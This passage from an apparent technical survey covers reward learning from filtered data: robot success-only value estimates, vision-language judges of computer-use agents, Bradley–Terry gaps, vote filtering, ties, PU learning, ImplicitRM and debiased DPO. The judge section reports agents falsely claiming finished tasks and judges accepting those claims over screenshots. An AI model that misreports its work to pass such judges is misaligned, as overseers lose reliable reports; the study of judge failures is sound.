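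The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, pick-and-place and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and on real towel folding by a human operator. In each dataset, half the episodes succeeded and half ran out of time. They compared the method with standard value estimates and with a version that skipped the second stage.

On all three tasks, the full method was best at recognising that successful attempts would finish in time, and on towel folding it did more than twice as well as the next-best method. But it was consistently the worst at recognising that the other attempts would not succeed within the usual time. Skipping the second stage partly reversed this trade-off, with the same data and share of failures.

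The loss occurs because the first stage uses only successes. If a state appears in any successful episode, the minimum in the update keeps the state's value close to the success-only estimate, however many other attempts from that state fail. For the two routes with $\gamma=0.9$, an exact version of the method would give the fast route a value of −0.46 or lower and the safe route −0.18 or higher, so it would still prefer the fast route, which fails 70% of the time. The correction suits policies that usually recover if given more time, as the towel folder did. It helped less with the square nut, where the policy could not recover after dropping it. Running some of the unfinished attempts for longer would show which case applies.

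### Judges of software agents

Developers of computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications, often use a vision-language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these judges on 1,019 runs, 43% of which had succeeded. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges received the agent's written reasoning, its actions and its last five screenshots.

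The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, 70% of them failures, its accuracy fell to 69.7% and the average judge's to 52%. The most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as a success. This accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. Often the agent had wrongly reported that it was finished, which Sun and colleagues call a false success.

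They attribute this leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account more than on the screenshots, rather than to a shortage of failures in the judges' training data. When they removed the text, average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts. Asking the same judge twice, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6% to 9%. The experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but not why. Training on too few failures could be one reason, since in successful runs an agent's claim to have finished is true.

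Sun and colleagues say that failed runs are scarce in open data. They collected extra ones for OS-Shepherd, their pair of judges, and balanced successes and failures in the final dataset. The table shows how training changed the smaller, 9-billion-parameter judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

| Test set and judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
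|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| All runs, after training | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Difficult runs, before training | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| Difficult runs, after training | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

Much of the change on difficult runs comes from a stricter threshold. The trained judge catches many more failures but also rejects about a third of the successes. Its balanced accuracy rose, so it also became somewhat better at telling successes from failures. The training combined new data, written explanations from stronger judges, and reinforcement learning on false successes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share of failures in the training data either.

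To filter OS-Shepherd's training data, Sun and colleagues had several strong judges label each run and kept only the runs on which almost all the judges agreed, about 85% of the total. This removes many uncertain labels, but it also removes difficult cases. Sun and colleagues' tests also show that judges tend to make mistakes on the same runs, so a failed run that they all label a success can stay in the training data with the wrong label.

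## Preference datasets and feedback without clear negatives

Reward models trained on pairwise preferences usually use the Bradley–Terry model, $P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $r$ is the learned score. If 70% of annotators prefer A, then $r(A)-r(B)=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that adding a constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a single score means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. For example, the best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) scored the responses in one benchmark between −33.5 and 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally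 likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair.

### Gaps that the comparisons leave open

Suppose a prompt asks for a short program. Answers A and B work, while C and D crash. Annotators compare A with B and 70% prefer A, then compare C with D and 60% prefer C. Nobody compares a working program with a crashing one. Both rows of scores below fit these votes perfectly.

| | A (works) | B (works) | C (crashes) | D (crashes) |
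|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 5.85 | 5.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Second set of scores | 0.85 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 5.00 |

More votes on the same two pairs would not help. But if annotators also compared B with C, and 95% preferred B, the gap between B and C would be 2.94 and the remaining gaps could be calculated. The model would then predict that 98.5% of annotators prefer A to D, although nobody compared them.

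A neural network scores responses to different prompts using shared features, so comparisons on other prompts may supply information that one prompt's comparisons lack. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, explains that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the data determine only the weights that affect the difference in reward between compared responses. If the two programs in every pair either both work or both crash, the feature "works" always cancels out, and its weight could be anything.

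Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset links the responses that matter at test time. For any two reward functions that the model could learn, they divide the functions' average squared disagreement over the compared pairs by the variance of their difference over the test responses. The dataset's connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is zero if two reward functions agree on every comparison in the data but rank the test responses differently, as in the table. The bound on the reward model's error is proportional to one over the connectivity.

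A simulation with 16 items varied how good the losing responses were. Connectivity was low when the losers were nearly always terrible, and also when they were nearly always close to the best. Low connectivity predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

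| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller score gaps, which fits the theory. However, PKU-SafeRLHF was no less accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of prompt. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them.

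### Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones

A developer with an automatic checker can make comparisons without annotators by pairing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. *V-STaR* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematics and code. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the incorrect solutions, but V-STaR used them to train a verifier, which picks the best of several candidate solutions.

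A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues gives the scores that such training should produce. If the winner and the loser of each pair are independent draws, given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model recovers

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ is the distribution of winners and $p_-$ the distribution of losers. When the winners are successes and the losers are failures, Bayes' rule turns this into the log-odds of success, plus a constant for the prompt.

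The robot with two routes took the fast route in 25% of its successes and 87.5% of its failures, and the safe route in the rest. The safe route scores $\log(0.75/0.125)=1.79$ and the fast route scores $\log(0.25/0.875)=-1.25$. The gap of 3.04 equals the true gap in log-odds between success rates of 90% and 30%. The gap would be the same if the curator had kept a random tenth of the failures, because the mix of routes among them would not change. The developer would not need to know what fraction was kept.

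Artificial failures do not have this property, because both routes would score zero if rewound videos were the losers. A rewound video is also an edited copy of a success, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit pairs in which one response is an edit of the other. When it does not fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model fitted and 6.6 when it did not.

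A strict success filter leaves no such pairs to train on. The ROBOMETER experiment on robot videos is still the most direct evidence that real failures help in comparisons.

### Filters on responses and filters on votes

Filtering preference data based on the responses has different effects from filtering it based on the votes. Suppose a curator drops every pair with a response longer than 2,000 words. This doesn't change annotators' votes on the remaining pairs, so the estimated reward gaps between those responses stay correct. However, the dataset no longer compares the longer responses with anything.

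*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings (2026)* addresses a similar problem in product rankings. People can compare only the items they come across, so comparisons with niche items are scarce. The paper corrects for this with inverse probability weights based on each item's exposure. These weights can restore the influence of rare comparisons, but they can't replace comparisons that nobody made.

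A filter on votes changes the preferences themselves. Suppose three annotators judge every pair independently, and the curator keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If each annotator prefers A with probability $p$, the share of kept pairs in which A wins is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3+(1-p)^3}.$$

For $p=0.7$ this is $0.343/0.370=92.7\%$. The filter cubes the odds, which triples their logarithm, so the estimated reward gap between A and B grows from 0.85 to 2.54. The estimated gap triples for every other pair too, whatever its $p$, so the order of the responses stays the same.

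Picking the best of several responses depends only on the order of their rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. Developers usually maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the original model writes A and B equally often and $\beta=1$, the new policy writes A 70% of the time with the correct rewards and 92.7% of the time with the tripled ones. Tripling the rewards therefore reduces B, which three in ten annotators prefer, from 30% of the model's output to 7.3%.

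A developer who knows the rule can divide the scores by three, or triple $\beta$. This repair fails if the annotators did not vote independently or if the filter varied between pairs. If coding pairs needed five matching votes and other pairs needed three, the score gaps would be five times too large for coding pairs and three times too large for the rest. The filter also removes a larger share of close pairs. It keeps 73% of pairs with a 90% preference, 37% of those with a 70% preference and 25% of those with an even split.

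Filtering preferences by strength also inflates the gap between responses. Suppose 40% of annotators find response A much better, 30% find it slightly better, 20% find response B slightly better and 10% find B much better. Keeping only the "much better" votes raises A's share from 70% to 80%.

### What the datasets leave out

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could not call a tie, but they could declare that neither response was valid. The team then applied several filters:

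- They excluded the "neither response is valid" votes.
- They kept the three votes closest to each other and averaged them.
- They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest votes were still more than two points apart.
- They dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

This left 7,118 pairs. Using only the three closest votes can hide disagreement among annotators. For example, with votes of −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest are 1, 2 and 2, so a pair that split the annotators three to two enters the data as a clear win for the second response.

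*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations when filtering the ratings behind this dataset.

In its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues were stricter about bad responses, removing every pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid response. They released the pairs whose preference scores averaged zero but did not train reward models on them. Llama 3's developers distinguished four strengths of preference and, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), discarded the two weakest. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, has separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers. The basic Bradley–Terry loss cannot represent either vote.

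Dropping pairs of bad responses does less harm than deleting failures from robot data, because bad responses can remain in pairs with good ones, and the reward model can still learn the gap between good and bad from those. But it gets less evidence about which of two bad responses is worse. This matters when a weak policy starts training, because most of its responses are bad. The "neither" vote is also the only one that rates responses on an absolute scale, so without it there is no way to tell from the data whether the winner of a pair was any good.

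Curators often justify these filters by the agreement they produce. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a standard measure of agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after filtering. But removing disagreements raises agreement even if the votes are random. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this circularity in an audit of the HelpSteer3 data, where checking labels against the votes that formed them gave 100% agreement at every preference strength. The audit therefore relied on a held-out annotator, whose votes supported the view that preference strength matters. The audit did not establish that "much better" means three times the gap of "slightly better".

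*Diverging Preferences* (2024) collects pairs on which annotators disagree from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs. It excludes cases where annotators had only slight preferences. Agreement filters delete the kind of pair it collects.

### What happens when the pairs go back in

Filtering helped the reward model a little. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues restored the 10% of pairs with scattered votes and retrained the model, its score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better response, fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also used all the votes instead of the closest three.

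The test measures only which of two responses scores higher, so it would not detect gaps that are three times too large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later described other weaknesses in RewardBench, such as correct and incorrect mathematics answers that differ in formatting. Neither team reports restoring the pairs near zero or the pairs of invalid responses.

Another result in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. In the example above with four groups of annotators, giving strong votes a weight of 3 and slight votes a weight of 1 would raise A's share from 70% to 75%. Like weighting robot episodes by their returns, this weighting distorts the estimates but can still improve the choices.

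Ties have had more attention. Liu and colleagues keep them by giving each pair a label $Z$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and minimising

$$-Z\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1).$$

Their one condition is that the labels average to the true preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, and annotators choose it 60% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time. The average label is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, as required. If a curator drops the ties, only votes for the first response remain, and the estimated preference rises from 80% to 100%.

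Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce the noise in learning if the condition holds. In their experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate, as did replacing some ordinary pairs with tied ones while keeping the total number of pairs the same. Real annotators may not meet the condition, since one person may choose "slightly better" where another would choose a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the labels in the instructions, for instance by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would agree.

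*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found that tied pairs helped. It lacked human data with ties, so it used one language model to label ties in HH-RLHF and another to judge the results. The finding therefore depends on what those models count as a tie, and one of them seemed to count too many pairs as ties.

The benefit does not always appear. *RENEW* (2026), which trains world models on preferences between their predictions, compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 in three simulated environments. The differences were small, and neither method was consistently better. In this study, a tie meant that two predictions had exactly equal errors, which is rarer and less informative than two answers that people find equally good.

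### Learning from positives alone

Many users never compare responses, but they do copy, share or click on them, which suggests approval. Doing nothing is ambiguous, because satisfied users often do nothing too. The data therefore contain some positives and a large unlabelled group that mixes positives and negatives.

Positive–unlabelled learning, or PU learning, trains a classifier on data like this. Let $\tau$ be the share of positives among the unlabelled cases, and let $\ell_0$ be the loss from calling a case negative. The average of $\ell_0$ over the unlabelled cases mixes the two kinds, so the part due to negatives is

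$$(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\ell_0]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell_0]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\ell_0].$$

Both terms on the right can be computed without a single labelled negative. (With a flexible network the difference can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so a common variant stops it at zero.)

This can help with a success filter. Suppose a developer has the file of robot successes, 25% of which took the fast route, and runs new attempts without scoring them. Half of the new attempts take the fast route. If the developer knows that 60% of attempts succeed, the share of fast attempts among the failures is $(0.5-0.6\times0.25)/0.4=0.875$. This is correct, and so are the estimated success rates of 30% for the fast route and 90% for other attempts.

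The method requires the share of positives, which has to come from another source. A developer who assumed 50% would get success rates of 25% and 75%. The method also requires uniform labelling, where every positive has the same chance of getting a label. If operators had deleted clumsy successes, the successes in the file would not represent all successes, and the subtraction would give the wrong result.

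Xu and Denil applied the idea to robotics in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). A common form of imitation learning trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the robot's own attempts and uses its output as the reward. As the robot improves, the classifier learns to classify good attempts as failures. Xu and Denil treated the robot's attempts as unlabelled rather than as failures.

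Uniform labelling is unrealistic for chatbots. People often copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it. PU learning that assumes uniform labelling would therefore wrongly classify many casual replies as disliked.

### ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for this case. For each prompt and response $X$, let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes the response and $T$ be 1 if the user is in a state to act on it. The log records only the product

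$$Y=Y^*\cdot T,$$

so a copy requires both. This gives four groups, three of which look the same in the log.

| Group | Likes the response ($Y^*$) | Would act ($T$) | Copy recorded ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ImplicitRM trains two networks. One estimates the probability $a(X)$ that the user likes the response, and this becomes the reward model. The other estimates the probability $b(X)$ that the user would act. A copied response certainly belongs to the first group. For a response that nobody copied, the method divides its weight among the other three groups:

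$$\phi_{\text{neg, active}}=\frac{(1-a)\,b}{1-ab},\qquad \phi_{\text{pos, passive}}=\frac{a\,(1-b)}{1-ab},\qquad \phi_{\text{neg, passive}}=\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{1-ab}.$$

(The published version adds a small constant to each for numerical stability.) If $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, an uncopied response counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. The reward model then trains on the usual classification loss with these fractions as labels:

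$$-\big(\phi_{\text{pos, active}}+\phi_{\text{pos, passive}}\big)\log a(X)-\big(\phi_{\text{neg, active}}+\phi_{\text{neg, passive}}\big)\log\big(1-a(X)\big).$$

The network for acting has a matching loss, in which the two groups are active and passive. Each training step recalculates the fractions from the current networks, then updates both networks while holding the fractions fixed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if the fractions $\phi$ equal the true probabilities of the groups, the loss is unbiased, meaning that its average equals that of the loss with every $Y^*$ known. But these probabilities depend on the true probability that a user likes the response, which the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find the correct fractions. The derivation also assumes that, for a given response, whether a user likes it is independent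 of whether they are ready to act.

### Whether liking and acting can be told apart

Suppose users copy a response 30% of the time. Perhaps 60% like it and half of those copy it, or 50% like it and 60% of those copy it, or everyone likes it and 30% copy it. These explanations fit the log equally well because its likelihood depends only on $ab$, the product of the fraction of users who like the response and the fraction of those who copy it.

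ImplicitRM's training procedure does not choose between them either. If the true copying rate is $p$ and the networks can fit any value, one full update changes the estimate of liking to

$$a_{\text{new}}=p+(1-p)\,\frac{a(1-b)}{1-ab}.$$

Whenever $ab=p$, the update leaves $a$ unchanged. For example, when $p=0.3$, the update gives $0.3+0.7\times0.43=0.6$ for $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, and it gives 0.3 for $a=0.3$ and $b=1$. Training therefore stops at the first pair it reaches that satisfies $ab=p$.

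The equations are also symmetric. Swapping $a$ and $b$ only swaps the two losses, so the equations don't determine which network is the reward model. In the experiments, the two networks had the same inputs and architecture. If they started with identical outputs, they would get identical updates and both settle at $\sqrt p$, or 0.55 for a copying rate of 30%. With random starting weights, how they split the product depends on chance and on the networks' tendency to learn some patterns faster than others.

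The copy rate still gives a lower bound on how many users like a response. The model assumes that users copy only responses they like, so at least 30% of users like this one. If a more prominent copy button, shown to a random half of users, raised the rate to 45%, the lower bound would rise to 45%. If readiness to act depends only on the prompt, it also cancels out in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. When users copy one answer 30% of the time and another 20%, 1.5 times as many users like the first as the second. This is enough to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to compare an answer about chemistry with a casual chat. To estimate the actual share of users who like a response, a developer could again use an audit sample, asking randomly chosen users whether they liked it.

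### The experiments with simulated feedback

Wang, Yang and colleagues used three datasets with complete labels because they had no logs of real clicks: HelpSteer (ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall scores from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They split each scale at its median into liked and disliked, then hid some of the labels but kept all the test labels. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain, for ImplicitRM and some of its 15 competitors.

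| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| SDR (weights and predictions combined) | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM (PU learning) | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SelectMix (learning with noisy labels) | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

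ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets. SelectMix and several other methods had lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer, and SelectMix and one PU method had lower error on UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating missing feedback as dislike was largest when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, the difference in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

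The simulation did not include the problem that ImplicitRM is meant to solve. The researchers set the probability of acting to 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one, then hid positive labels at random until the chosen share remained. Every liked response was therefore equally likely to be recorded as copied, whether it was a factual answer or casual chat, which matches the uniform labelling that ordinary PU learning assumes. The probability of acting also depended on whether the response was liked, contrary to the assumption behind ImplicitRM's derivation.

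In such data the copying rate rises with the rate of liking, so a method can do well without separating the two. If 80% of users like a response and half of those users copy it, the copying rate is 40%. The symmetric solution would estimate $\sqrt{0.4}=63\%$, which is closer to the truth. For a response that 10% like, it would estimate 22%, which is further from the truth than the copying rate of 5%. If users copied half of the facts they liked but a tenth of the chats, the same solution would estimate 55% for a fact that 60% like and 30% for a chat that 90% like, so it would rank the two in the wrong order.

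In an ablation, freezing the network that models the probability of acting lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646. The researchers conclude that this probability varies between responses, but their simulation gave all liked responses the same chance of a label. A likelier reason for the drop is that the frozen network's average probability was wrong.

The ImplicitRM paper also used the reward models to train two language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the larger model responded safely 93% of the time with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competitor and 84% with the naive method. Another language model judged safety and counted every refusal as safe, so these scores do not show whether the trained model also refuses harmless requests.

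### Correcting a biased judge

*CausalRM* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also trains reward models on observational feedback, which users give during ordinary use without a researcher deciding which responses they judge. The bias in such data comes from which users give feedback and which responses they give it on. Ovaisi and colleagues used a Heckman correction to address a related problem in search clicks.

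Debiased preference optimisation corrects a different error, in which every pair has a label but some labels are wrong. Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge pairs, and these models tend to favour long answers, answers in first position and answers from models like themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many such labels with a smaller set of human ones.

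They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write a response than the original one, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Their debiased version, DDPO, minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\hat Z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat Z_i)-\ell(Z_i)\big],$$

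where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\hat Z_i$ the AI judge's label and $Z_i$ the human one. The judge also labels the human set, and the second sum estimates how much its errors distort the loss.

Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 80% of the pairs in a large collection. On 500 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The correction subtracts this 20-point difference from the judge's rate on the large collection, which gives an estimate of 60%. The small human sample adds a standard error of roughly 2 points.

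The weight $w_i$ corrects for the fact that the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Each response in a human-labelled pair has a ratio, which is its probability under the model that produced the AI-labelled data divided by its probability under the model that produced the human-labelled data. The weight is the product of the pair's two ratios. If the first model is twice as likely as the second to produce each response, the pair has a weight of four.

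A second method, DIPO, estimates the probability that people prefer the new model's responses without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Xia and colleagues prove that it makes the best possible use of the two kinds of label when there is plenty of data. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, both methods performed nearly as well as training with human labels for every pair. *DeDPO* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, applies the same kind of correction to image generators, and the resulting models reportedly match or outperform those trained entirely on human labels.

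The table sets out which bias each correction addresses.

| Method | What is wrong with the data | What the correction relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for observed rankings | Some items rarely appear in comparisons | Estimates of each item's exposure |
| PU learning | Some positives have no label | The share of positives, and uniform labelling |
| ImplicitRM | Some kinds of positive get fewer labels | A split between liking and acting that the log does not determine |
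| DDPO and DIPO | An AI judge gives wrong labels | Human labels on a smaller set of similar pairs |

DDPO uses human-labelled pairs as an audit sample, so they must cover the cases where the judge goes wrong. If the annotators' guidelines excluded every pair with a crashing program, no weighting of the remaining pairs could represent the excluded ones, and a judge's bias towards long crashing programs would go uncorrected.
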